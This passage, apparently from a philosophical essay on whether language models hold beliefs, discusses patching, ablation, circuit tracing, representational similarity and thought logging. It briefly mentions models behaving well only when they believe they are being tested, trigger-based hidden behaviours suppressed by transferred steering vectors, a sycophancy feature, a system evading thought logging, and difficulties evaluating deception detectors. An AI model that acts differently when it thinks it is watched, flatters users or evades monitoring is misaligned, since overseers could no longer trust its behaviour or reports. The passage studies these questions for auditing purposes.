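For example, if the probability is 0.9 for version A, 0.1 for version B and 0.7 after patching, the share is 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%.

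Copying a state from A into B tests whether that state is enough to produce the conclusion, while copying from B into A tests whether the conclusion depends on it. The two experiments may agree if the train is the only evidence against the butler. If both versions also say that the hotel was closed, the model may answer "lying" whichever state the researcher copies, and patching will reveal very little about the train's role.

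Ablation removes content from a network's activations without substituting other content. A researcher may set some activations to zero, replace them with their average over many prompts, or remove only the part that lies along one direction. Zero can be a poor choice because the network may never produce it in normal use, so a worse answer may be due to the strange input to later layers rather than the loss of information. An average is usually less disruptive, but it still isn't equivalent to the model having no opinion about trains.

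### Self-repair

When researchers ablate one attention head in a language model, later parts of the network sometimes make up for some of the loss by changing what they contribute. This effect, called self-repair, creates the same difficulty that Stich found in Clark's test, because an ablation with little effect could mean that the head was idle or that something else took over from it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, similarly argues that causal tracing may find only part of what is responsible for an answer, because several layers of a network often do similar work.

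Self-repair can happen without a second line of reasoning like Clouseau's memory of the hotel. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each block processes it, so when a researcher removes one large contribution, the rescaling makes the others larger, which can restore part of the answer.

In a network, unlike in Clouseau, a researcher can ablate the state for the train belief while holding whatever the hotel belief contributes at its value from the original run. This prevents the hotel belief from compensating for the ablation. The table shows what she should see if either belief is enough for the conclusion and an idle belief would produce it when the other is missing.

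| Used in the original run | Ablate train, let the rest respond | Ablate train, hold hotel fixed | Ablate hotel, hold train fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only | lying | no conclusion | lying |
| Hotel only | lying | lying | no conclusion |
| Both | lying | lying | lying |

Clark's test corresponds to the column in which the rest of the network responds. That column doesn't distinguish the three cases, but the other two do. So Clark's simple test fails when an output is overdetermined, but the question of which belief caused the output can still be answered.

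To run these experiments, the researcher must already have found separate states for the train and the hotel, which Ramsey and colleagues said a distributed network lacks. If she finds them and they behave as the table predicts, the claim is false of that network. If she doesn't find them, the claim may be true, or she may have looked in the wrong places. Holding one part fixed while changing another also puts the network into a combination of states it might never reach by itself, so she may learn little about normal operation from a surprising result.

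In practice, a belief will seldom be either the whole cause of an output or no part of it. The belief about the train might contribute a lot and the belief about the hotel a little, which is easy to describe in folk-psychological terms. It is harder when the two beliefs interact in the network, so that the effect of removing both is not the sum of the effects of removing each. There may then be no correct way to say how much each belief contributed, just as there is no correct way to say how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

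### Dallas, Texas and Austin

A language model that completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" may have worked out the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which must often appear together in its training text. In the second case, the model would be a little like Clouseau repeating an old conclusion without going through the reasoning again.

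Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They used circuit tracing, which follows how features inside the model activate one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

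A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found the swap convincing evidence that the features are more than correlations. It is better evidence than a probe that can read "Texas" from the activations. If the model had only stopped answering "Austin", the swap might simply have damaged it. But the model answered "Sacramento", as we would expect if later steps look up the capital of whichever state the features represent.

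The swap also bears on Ramsey and colleagues' doubt that one of a network's dispositions could help produce an answer while another did nothing. Claude presumably has a disposition to go from Texas to Austin and another to go from California to Sacramento. The Texas disposition helped produce the answer in the original run, and the California one did after the swap. The same weights may well underlie both dispositions, but they depend on different features, and the researchers could switch from one to the other.

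The experiment is less informative about whether a direct association also contributed. Such an association would favour "Austin" even after the swap. The answer "Sacramento" shows that the route through the state was stronger in the altered run, where the researchers had activated the California features, but a direct association could still have contributed in the original run. To measure its contribution, a researcher could suppress the Texas features without adding any others, hold the rest of the route through Texas fixed, and see how much of the probability of "Austin" remained.

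It is also unclear which beliefs the experiment identifies. A state that represents only the concept of Texas isn't a belief. The natural candidates are the beliefs that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas. The swap presumably changed neither belief, only the intermediate result that connects them. If Clouseau were working out which county the hotel was in, and somebody made him think of a different county halfway through, his final answer would change too, though he might not have changed his mind about where the hotel was. The evidence that Claude used its information about Dallas is therefore indirect. It comes from the tracing, which found that the Dallas features activated the Texas features.

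### One network, many algorithms

These results depend on how the researchers decide which activations stand for Texas. With enough freedom in that decision, a researcher could find a step through Texas in a network that has no such step.

Suppose a model has memorised a list that pairs each city with a state capital, and represents nothing about states. A researcher wants to show that it finds the state and then the capital. She defines the activation patterns for Dallas, Houston and El Paso as "Texas", and those for Los Angeles and San Diego as "California". To change "Texas" to "California", she replaces the pattern for Dallas with the pattern for Los Angeles. The model answers "Sacramento", as she predicted, and the same method would work for every pair of cities on her list. But the information about which cities are in which states comes from her definitions, not from the model. As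 long as each input has a different pattern, she could use the same trick to fit the model to almost any procedure that gives the right answers.

A researcher can guard against this by restricting the map between activations and the steps of the proposed algorithm. Often she allows only linear maps, so "Texas" has to correspond to a direction or a small set of directions. She can also fit the map on some cities and test it on others, since a list that covers only Dallas, Houston and El Paso would not work for Fort Worth. Finally, she can try the same procedure on a network with random weights, where it should fail.

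Each of these restrictions relies on assumptions. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that a model had no representation of certain states if the model encoded them in a curved arrangement that no linear map could read. But if she allowed every possible map, a successful test would provide almost no evidence. It is reasonable to treat success under strict rules as good evidence for a step, and failure as weak evidence against it.

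### Tacit knowledge

W. V. Quine raised a similar problem in 1970 about the theory that speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state. Many sets of rules describe the same behaviour, so he asked how we could tell which set guides it. Martin Davies, whose requirement of a common mechanism for inferences about bachelors came up earlier, proposed an answer that Budding applies to language models.

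Davies distinguishes tacit knowledge from both explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database has explicit knowledge. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally well to a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule fits its behaviour better, but not how the network works inside. For tacit knowledge, Davies requires a component that is a common cause of all the related outputs. A network with tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris would use one mechanism to answer every question about where the tower is, so altering that mechanism would change all those answers. In a network that had memorised the answer to each question separately, a similar alteration would change only one.

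This condition is relevant to the Clouseau example because a belief can be active on one occasion and idle on another only if something persists across both. If a model had a separate mechanism for every question about the hotel, it would be unclear what it meant to call its belief about the hotel idle.

Davies thought that distributed networks couldn't meet his conditions, since they have no element that is identical across all inputs about the same thing. Budding replies that similarity is enough, because a language model gives similar inputs nearby vectors, which can lead it to process them in the same way. She cites the ROME experiments as evidence that some models have common causes. In those experiments, an edit to one statement usually changed the answers to paraphrases of it and left most unrelated answers unchanged.

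This evidence is weaker than it looks, because edits with ROME also work at layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact. Budding acknowledges this and calls the evidence preliminary. The edits suggest that different wordings of a question lead to similar activations somewhere in the network, but the edited mechanism may not be the one that normally produces the answer.

Tacit knowledge would not automatically count as belief either. Budding notes that philosophers often distinguish the two because people are usually unaware of what they know tacitly and use it only for particular tasks, such as forming sentences. A belief is available for many purposes. For example, Clouseau can use his belief about the train to catch a liar or plan his journey home.

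### What a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for the contents that a model has available for many purposes at once. The idea comes from a theory that the brain makes only a few of its contents available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing remains automatic.

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens to find a similar selection in language models. Sutradhar and Roger used this tool to look for words like "false". MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how much each activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations it picks out the J-space. They report that a model can describe these contents, call them up and hold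 them when asked, and use them as intermediate steps in reasoning that it doesn't write down. Many different later computations can also use the same contents as inputs.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. They are neuroscientists who helped develop the brain theory on which the work is based. They discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, while the researchers were still revising their paper, partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's questions, so their commentary is well informed but not wholly independent.

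If "train" appeared in the J-space while a model was deciding whether the butler was lying, and "hotel" didn't, that would be some evidence that the model was using information about the train. But the lens measures an average effect over many contexts, and a representation that usually affects the output may have had no effect this time. The lens also gives words, and "train" alone doesn't show whether the model represents the train as running. And if much of a model's processing is automatic, the hotel might influence the answer without appearing in the J-space. Similarly, Clouseau might mention the train because it was on his mind, although the hotel had made him suspicious. So the lens can suggest which states to test, but a researcher would still have to ablate them to find out what effect they had on that occasion.

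How much this matters depends on what an auditor wants to know. Suppose a model refuses to write malicious software during a test. It may have refused because it took the request to be harmful, because it believed it was being tested, or both. If the auditor wants to explain the refusal, she has to deal with Stich's objection, and she needs experiments that stop one reason from taking over when she removes the other. If she wants to predict what the model will do when it doesn't think it is being tested, Clark's simple test is better. She should remove the state that represents the test and let everything else respond. If the model still refuses because the request's harmfulness now stops it, that is what she needed to find out, even if harmfulness played no part in the original refusal.

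## Whether networks that believe the same thing share an internal property

Ramsey and colleagues called the networks that store a given proposition "chaotically disjunctive", with nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe. If they are right, an auditor who finds a state in one model that works like a belief has little reason to look for the same state in the next model.

For very simple networks, the claim is false. The toy network about copper and gold accepts a sentence if the weighted sum of the sentence's inputs, plus any bias, is positive. The input pattern for "Copper conducts electricity" is +1, +1, +1, +1, so a network of this type accepts it exactly when *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ + *b* is greater than zero. This short formula covers infinitely many networks whose weights differ enormously.

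That formula only restates the verdict on copper, but we can learn more from several verdicts together. Suppose we know only that a network of this type is right about copper, wood, silver and gold. If we add its totals for copper, silver and gold and subtract its total for wood, we get exactly twice its total for "Mercury conducts electricity", whose pattern is +1, +1, −1, +1. The totals for copper, silver and gold are positive and the total for wood is negative, so the total for mercury must be positive. A network with weights of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 therefore accepts the sentence about mercury, and so does one with weights of 2.5, 2.5, 1.5 and 2.5. We can predict the same of any other network of this type that gets the first four sentences right, without looking at its weights.

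The prediction works because all these networks receive the sentences in the same code and have no hidden units. Real networks use different codes and have hidden units, so they share no common list of weights to put into a formula. Smolensky later took up the issue in "On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology: A Case for Belief", and Stich and Ted Warfield replied in the same collection, *Connectionism*. Other researchers switched from comparing weights to comparing activations.

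### Comparing distances

Suppose four networks process the same three sentences. The table gives their hidden-unit activations and the distances between the resulting points. The third network has three hidden units and the others have two.

| Network | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | 1 | 2 | √5 |
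| Second | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) | 1 | 2 | √5 |
| Third | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 3, 5) | (6, 0, 5) | 3 | 6 | 3√5 |
| Fourth | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | √5 |

The first two networks have little in common when compared unit by unit. For example, sentence 2 switches on the first unit in one and the second unit in the other. But the distances between their points are identical, because rotating the first network's arrangement by a quarter turn gives the second's. The third network has the same arrangement, but three times larger and in a space with one more dimension.

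Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, turned this observation into a measure of similarity. They give two networks the same *m* inputs and calculate the distance between every pair of hidden states within each network, which produces a list of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances for each. The similarity of the networks is the correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the distances in one increase linearly with those in the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling all of a network's hidden states doesn't change the correlation. In the table, the first network has a correlation of 1 with the second and third, and −0.16 with the fourth.

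Laakso and Cottrell were defending the philosopher Paul Churchland's theory that two concepts are similar in meaning to the extent that their points lie close together in a network's activation space. This would explain why different people largely agree about which things are alike, and why people recognise a word faster just after reading a related one. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that your concept and mine can be close together only if they are in the same space, and spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same. Churchland would therefore need to know when two dimensions have the same meaning, which was the sort of question his theory was supposed to answer. Laakso and Cottrell replied that we can compare the distances between points in one network directly with those in another, without interpreting the dimensions, even if the two spaces have different numbers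 of them.

### The colour networks

They tested the measure on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were readings of how much light each sample reflected at different wavelengths. Laakso and Cottrell presented the samples in four codes, which they compared to the senses of different species:

- "real", with 12 readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1
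- "binary", with the same 12 readings written as 96 ones and zeros
- "Gaussian", with each reading spread over five input units as a bump
- "sequential", with nothing but the three digits of the sample's place in the list

The last code is less absurd than it looks, because the list was ordered by colour. Five networks with three hidden units were trained on each code, each starting from different random weights.

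Networks trained on the same code had correlations above 0.87. Networks trained on different codes also agreed well. Correlations were above 0.8 among networks trained on the real, binary and Gaussian codes, and somewhat lower between these and networks trained on the sequential code. In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with others trained on the same code. The networks hadn't simply copied their inputs, since the correlation between hidden states and inputs was only about 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential one.

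The agreement between networks with different input encodings is less impressive than the agreement between networks with the same encoding. Three of the encodings were rather similar to begin with: the real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of almost 1 with each other, and the binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the rest, which makes it the fairest test. In the experiment with different numbers of hidden units, the correlation between sequential and real networks fell to about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought this was most likely because they had trained the networks for less time. They may be right, but the networks had trained for long enough to agree closely with others that used the same encoding.

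Any high correlation is also partly due to the task, because all the networks learned the same five categories. If two networks both put reds close to other reds and far from blues, many of their distances will match for that reason alone.

Networks that get the categories right don't always arrange them in the same way, however. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a wider range of networks. Networks that recognised faces could arrange the face categories differently, and the arrangements didn't always match which faces people would call similar. Networks that classified colours developed consistent arrangements that matched human judgements about colour. One possible explanation is that colours have a natural order, with orange between red and yellow, and the light readings reflect it, whereas a set of faces may have no such order.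 If so, whether networks that believe the same thing share an arrangement depends largely on whether propositions are more like colours or more like faces. It's hard to say what lies between the proposition that the bridge is closed and the proposition that gravity weakens with distance.

Besides distances, two networks could share clusters of hidden states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nicholas Shea's proposal that these clusters carry content. Networks with different architectures could then both have a cluster for red samples. A cluster is a better candidate than a distance for something like a belief, because it can misrepresent a sample. If a purple sample falls in the red cluster, the network has in effect misjudged it.

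### Fodor and Lepore's reply

Churchland announced that Laakso and Cottrell's work had decisively answered the objection. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had confused neural spaces with semantic spaces. Each dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while each dimension of a semantic space is a property that a concept may represent its object as having, such as hardness or weight. They argued that Laakso and Cottrell had at most shown how creatures with different numbers of neurons could be in similar neural states. Showing that such creatures have thoughts with similar contents would take a further argument.

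Fodor and Lepore imagined someone whose concept of a rock involves only hardness, colour and weight. You agree with him about all three, but you also think that rocks are more animate than turtles and about as abstract as numbers. His semantic space fits inside yours, yet it would be odd to say that the two of you have similar concepts of a rock. The example works against Churchland's suggestion that we compare two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger. It works less well against comparing them by correlating the distances between concepts. If you place rocks close to animals and numbers and he doesn't, your distances will differ from his and the correlation will be lower.

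They made a similar point about neurons. A certain pattern in a small group of neurons might make an animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, are part of a larger brain, the pattern may no longer cause flight or anything else in particular, because its effects now depend on what the other neurons do. Similarly, an auditor who finds familiar-looking activations in a larger model would need to intervene on them to find out what they do there.

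A further objection does more damage to the idea that similar content could be enough. Someone who wants a diamond, and believes she can get one only at a certain shop, will tend to go there. That generalisation fails if we replace just one mention of the diamond with something merely similar, such as a zircon. Fodor and Lepore note that a landscape with a tiger in it may be very like one without, and that much of what minds are for is telling such situations apart. A network may well represent "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is open" similarly, since they are about the same bridge and share most of their words, but drivers who believe the first will tend to take a different route from drivers who believe the second.

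The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a different problem, about collateral information. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two people know very different things about their grandmothers, so the activation patterns for "grandmother" in their brains are bound to be far apart. If everything a person knows about grandmothers helps determine their concept of a grandmother, hardly any two people share that concept. All theories that define meaning by how states relate to one another have this problem. It's probably milder among language models than among people, since developers train them on overlapping collections of text and they lack the personal experience that makes people's knowledge of grandmothers differ.

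### Multiple realisation and jade

At the end of their reply, Fodor and Lepore noted that the question about neurons arises for anything that can be made of different materials. Valves and transistors can both be amplifiers, and pieces of wood and plastic can both be pawns. Fodor had built an influential argument on this point in the 1970s, using the example of Gresham's law in economics, which states that bad money drives out good. Coins, banknotes and strings of shells can all be money, and physics has no general description that covers them. Nobody concludes from this that money doesn't exist or that the law is about nothing. So things that belong to a single kind in one science may have no obvious similarity when another science describes them.

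The argument offers a reply to Ramsey and colleagues. Networks that store *p* may form a kind in psychology even if they don't form one in the study of weights. But Ramsey and colleagues restricted their argument to networks meant to be the psychological theory itself, rather than an implementation of one. If a description of weights and activations is the best psychology we can have, there is no higher-level science in which belief could play the part that money plays in economics. The reply therefore needs some evidence that generalisations about belief hold for networks, such as evidence that models that accept both "if *p*, then *q*" and *p* usually also accept *q*.

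Jaegwon Kim argued that multiple realisation helps psychology less than Fodor thought. His example was jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who measures the density of jadeite has no reason to expect the same density in nephrite, which is in fact lighter. Kim thought the same would be true of any mental state with very different physical realisers. If what a state does depends on what it's made of, findings about one realiser will extend to the others only when they are sufficiently alike, and then the realisers aren't very different after all.

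Kim's example is convincing for density, but other predictions about jade do extend from one mineral to the other. Carvers value both minerals because they are tough and take a polish. Someone who has carved only jadeite can reasonably expect nephrite to withstand carving, because people wouldn't have used both stones for the same things if one of them shattered. Whether jade is a projectable category therefore depends on what we want to project.

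The same goes for networks. Developers keep the models that plan routes well, so a finding about how models respond to news of a closed bridge may extend to a new model even if that model works quite differently inside. But developers don't select for where in the network the news is represented, so an auditor needs separate evidence to expect the belief at the same layer.

### Training data as the mechanism

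On Richard Boyd's account, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Tigers tend to have stripes, sharp teeth and a taste for meat because they inherit all of these from other tigers. For the belief that a bridge is closed, the cluster would include saying so, avoiding the bridge, concluding that deliveries will be late, and no longer doing any of this after hearing that the bridge has reopened.

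Language models could acquire the same cluster from the human writing they train on, without anyone building beliefs into them. Someone who writes that a bridge is closed is also likely to write about detours and delays, because she believes it is closed. A network that learns to continue her text has to learn which of these remarks go together.

There's some evidence that training on varied text connects the properties that go with believing a fact. Slocum and colleagues' models used an implanted claim in indirect reasoning after training on varied documents, but not after training on paraphrases of one description. So training on a fact doesn't produce these properties unless the training text connects them.

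Laakso and Cottrell's results suggest that training different networks on the same data can give them the same internal states. They trained five-unit networks on the real code, starting from ten different sets of random weights, and the networks had an average correlation of 0.929. A larger experiment could separate the effects of the training text from those of the starting weights. One group of models would start from different random weights and learn from the same text, and another would start from the same weights and learn from different texts. If the first group turned out more alike, that would be good evidence that the text produces the similarity.

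It's hard to separate the causes in this way for commercial models. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, but most also use transformers, and some train new models on the output of older ones. Models that start from the same trained network also inherit its weights. If a probe works on ten such models, it may be because of their shared origin, in which case an auditor would have little reason to expect it to work on a model that started from a different network.

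### Evidence from large models

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are converging on a shared representation of the world. They reported that vision models and language models increasingly represent the same things as alike as the models grow, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. They suggested that pictures and text both reflect the same reality, and that a good enough model of either will have to represent that reality.

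Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two models by comparing nearest neighbours. For each item, they listed the few items closest to it according to each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. A score of 1 means that the lists always match. With lists of ten drawn from a thousand items, chance would give a score of about 0.01. The best vision and language models in the study scored about 0.16, which is well above chance but means that they shared fewer than two neighbours in ten on average. The researchers left open whether this was strong agreement partly hidden by noise or weak agreement.

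Some scores also rise for reasons unrelated to what the models represent. Certain popular measures give high similarity scores to two sets of random numbers if there are many more units than inputs. Larger models have more units, so a researcher who used such a measure without correcting it could find convergence where there was none. Even if the convergence were real, the models might resemble each other because they represent the same world, or because they learned the same habits from the people who write captions and web pages. To tell which, we would need to test them on subjects that the web consistently gets wrong.

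The hypothesis is also weakest for the contents most relevant to belief. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that some information is available in only one medium. For example, it's hard to see how a picture could express support for free speech. Many propositions are similarly hard to convey in a picture. A photograph can show an empty bridge but not that the council closed it on Tuesday.

Language models might still have closely similar internal representations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues found evidence of this in models that turn passages of text into vectors for search engines. They trained a translator to convert one model's vectors into another's without showing it any passage in both forms. It succeeded for models with different architectures and training data. This would be impossible if the models arranged their vectors in unrelated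 ways, just as nobody could match two unlabeled maps of a country unless the coastlines had the same shape.

Sparse autoencoders give a less encouraging result. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and data find different features when they start from different random numbers. In one case, with about 131,000 features from a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared across runs. Other designs were more consistent. Since all the runs examined the same network, the differences come from the method and not from what the network represents. If an auditor's autoencoder finds a feature that represents being tested in one model but not in another, this doesn't show that the second model lacks the state, because training the autoencoder again might reveal the feature.

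### Moving a probe to another model

A truth direction found in one model can't simply be copied to another, as the first two networks in the table above show. Suppose sentence 3 is true and the others are false. In the first network, a probe with weights (0, 1) gives readings of 0, 0 and 2, so the true sentence has the highest reading. In the second network, the same probe gives 0, 1 and 0, so sentence 2, which is false, has the highest reading. The second network's points are the first network's points rotated by a quarter turn. If we rotate the probe the same way, its weights become (−1, 0) and it gives 0, 0 and 2 again.

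With real models, the researcher doesn't know the right turn in advance, but she can run many passages through both models, fit a map from one set of activations to the other, and use it to convert the probe. Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues did something similar in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). They learned maps between models and used them to transfer steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The converted vectors could make another model refuse harmful requests, or could suppress a hidden behaviour it had been trained to show in response to a trigger.

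This transfer is better evidence of a shared state than a similarity score, because the vector had the expected effect on a model in which nobody had searched for it. But refusal is a behavior, and a direction for it needn't represent any proposition. Successful transfer of a truth direction would be more relevant to belief, but it would show only that the two models mark sentences as true in corresponding ways. They could do so while disagreeing about which sentences are true.

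If the researcher fits the map on sentences chosen for being true or false, it may learn to match true sentences in one model with true sentences in the other, whether or not the models share an internal property. She can guard against this by fitting the map on ordinary text about other subjects, keeping it linear, and testing the converted probe on statements she did not use for fitting.

### One proposition at a time

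Two networks can have identical geometry and still classify every sentence differently. Network A classifies sentences about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. Reversing the signs of the four weights leading to its output unit, and of that unit's bias, produces a copy that classifies as false every sentence Network A classifies as true, and vice versa. The hidden units are unchanged, so the distances between hidden states are the same and the correlation is exactly 1. If a network's output shows which sentences it accepts, the two networks have no accepted sentences in common.

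Conversely, networks can represent the same proposition in the same readable form and still get a low similarity score. The fourth network in the table differs from the first only in that one unit's activations are twice as large and the other's are half as large. A probe with weights (0, 1) picks out sentence 3 in both networks, but their correlation is −0.16.

With a realistic number of sentences, overall similarity is even weaker evidence about any one of them. A thousand sentences have 499,500 pairwise distances, and each sentence is involved in only 999 of them, or 0.2%. Two models could place "this conversation is a test" quite differently without visibly changing their overall similarity.

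To show that models share a state for one proposition, a researcher would have to compare what the state does in each model. She could locate it in several models, record what strengthens or weakens it, and measure how the models' answers and plans change when she alters it. She would then predict the results for a new model before examining it. If the state responded to the same evidence and had the same effects in the new model, she would have found the kind of projectable feature that Ramsey and colleagues said was missing, even if the directions and layers were different. So far, researchers have come closest to this for broad properties such as truth and refusal. Most evidence about individual propositions comes from studying one model at a time.

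### Language models and people

A kind that includes every current language model might still exclude people. Townsend's colour networks arranged colours as people do, and neuroscientists compare distances in a similar way to match networks with brain recordings. A match shows that people and networks draw some of the same distinctions, but it doesn't show that they share beliefs, for the same reasons that a match between two networks doesn't.

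There are also more reasons to expect differences between people and models. People learn about bridges by crossing them, and they remember last week's closure without reading about it again. Calvo Garzón's problem also applies fully here, because a person's knowledge of her grandmother comes mostly from a childhood that no model has had. However, models learned from people's words, so they may have acquired whatever in those words connects a belief with its usual consequences.

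"Belief" could therefore turn out to be like "jade", which names two different minerals, with the states of people as one and those of language models as the other. This needn't trouble a researcher who wants to generalise from some models to others, since the models' states could still form a single kind, as jadeite does. It would matter if she relied on human psychology to infer what she hadn't observed in models. For example, people who think they are being watched often behave better because they care what others think of them. A model that represents that it's being tested might behave better for a reason that has no counterpart in people, so the things that make people relax might have no effect on it.

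## Using belief ascriptions to audit a network

An auditor usually asks what a model believes in order to answer some other question. She may want to know whether it is lying, that is, saying something false that it believes to be false. She may want to know what it is trying to do, which she can't work out from its actions without some idea of what it thinks they will achieve. Or she may want to know whether it behaves well only because it believes it is being tested. Some of these uses require much stronger assumptions about belief than others.

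### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed explaining AI systems by their propositional attitudes. He argued that knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a model that screens loan applications might represent that members of some group are often refused loans as a belief or as a goal.

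Chalmers set researchers the challenge of thought logging, which means building a program that takes a description of a network's computations and lists the network's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log is impossible, since anything that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. Chalmers therefore suggests restricting the log to occurrent attitudes or to the most significant ones. Ideally the log would also show which attitudes led to which, but the program would then have to answer, for each entry, the kind of question that Stich raised about Clouseau.

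No current method comes close. The table lists his main verdicts, including one on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before answering.

| Method | What it offers | What a thought log would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Shows which activations matter for an answer | It handles one fact at a time, chosen in advance, and ignores goals |
| Probes | Can read whole propositions, such as "there is a black piece on e4" | Each needs labelled examples, and nobody has an obvious way to extend them to goals |
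| Sparse autoencoders | Find features that nobody chose in advance | The features mostly correspond to concepts |
| Chain of thought | Comes in sentences, which may state goals and probabilities | It is often an inaccurate or incomplete record of the computation |

Autoencoders are the most open-ended of these methods, but their features are easy to misread. Anthropic's researchers trained one with 34 million features on a layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and just under half seemed interpretable. One feature, labelled "sycophancy", was active when the model was flattering someone. But people can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, so a log entry for "sycophancy" might record a trait of the model rather than a thought it had.

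In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to reading propositions from a model's activations. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match each name to its country. Using the probes together, they could tell that the model represented Greg as living in Italy. The method works only for kinds of proposition that the researchers have prepared for, and it identifies a proposition's content but not the model's attitude toward it, such as belief.

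Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades, and he admits that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it. He doesn't think thought logging requires a language of thought, or even a mind, because a thermostat could have his generalised attitudes. But an auditor who logs attitudes as separate entries assumes that a network's state divides into separate attitudes. The auditor could test that assumption by intervening on the state behind each entry.

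### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that this kind of project has the wrong starting point. Researchers usually pick an internal state, compare it with a list of what beliefs do, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, and call it a belief if it fits. But other states may fit the list just as well.

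Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. To accept a proposition is to treat it as settled for some practical purpose, whether or not you believe it. The delivery manager might plan tomorrow's routes as if the bridge will be closed, because a mistake would be expensive, while privately expecting it to be open. Like belief, acceptance guides action, applies to any subject and has to be fairly coherent. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, whereas belief is supposed to depend on the evidence. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't separate the two if nobody varied the stakes.

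Friedman and Duede also think that narrow experiments are easy to misinterpret. For example, when Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it can represent the last word of the second line before it starts that line. Iwan Williams noticed that a rival rhyme may still influence the line, and took this as a sign that the model isn't committed to its choice the way a person with an intention is. But people often choose a plan partly because it leaves a second plan open, so the influence of the rival word might be a sign of good planning.

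Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with research on weakly electric fish, which find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Researchers had been applying electrical signals to the whole fish. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces a signal on only a small part of the body. When they imitated this, they found a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Friedman and Duede want researchers working on language models to start by studying their behaviour too. Researchers would vary the model's instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and the conversation so far, and look for tests that a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question.

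Friedman and Duede give the example of an experiment by Geng and colleagues (2025). The models answered questions such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and then made a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, Geng and colleagues repeated the test and found that the models' answers and choices had both shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that we can state this result, and worry about it, without deciding whether the models believe anything.

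A defender of thought logging can accept most of this. A researcher can vary the stakes and the evidence while recording activations, using the distinction between belief and acceptance to decide what to look for. If the delivery model's state for "the bridge is closed" changed with the news about the bridge but not with the stakes, it would look much more like a belief. Friedman and Duede allow that work on mechanisms may produce important results, so they disagree with such a defender largely about where to begin.

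Friedman and Duede concede that behaviour in one context may not continue in another, and they regard the resulting slow progress as a virtue. The defender's stronger reply is that an auditor can't observe real use before release, and if the model can tell tests from real use, running more tests won't solve the problem. An auditor who can find and alter the state that marks the situation as a test has at least some evidence about what the model would do without it. She still needs behavioural experiments to find out whether she has altered the right state.

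### When a false answer is a lie

Lie detection depends on belief more directly than any other auditing task. A wrong answer given out of ignorance is not a lie, so a lie detector should not flag it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test such a detector, because they can't confidently label a model's answers as honest or deceptive.

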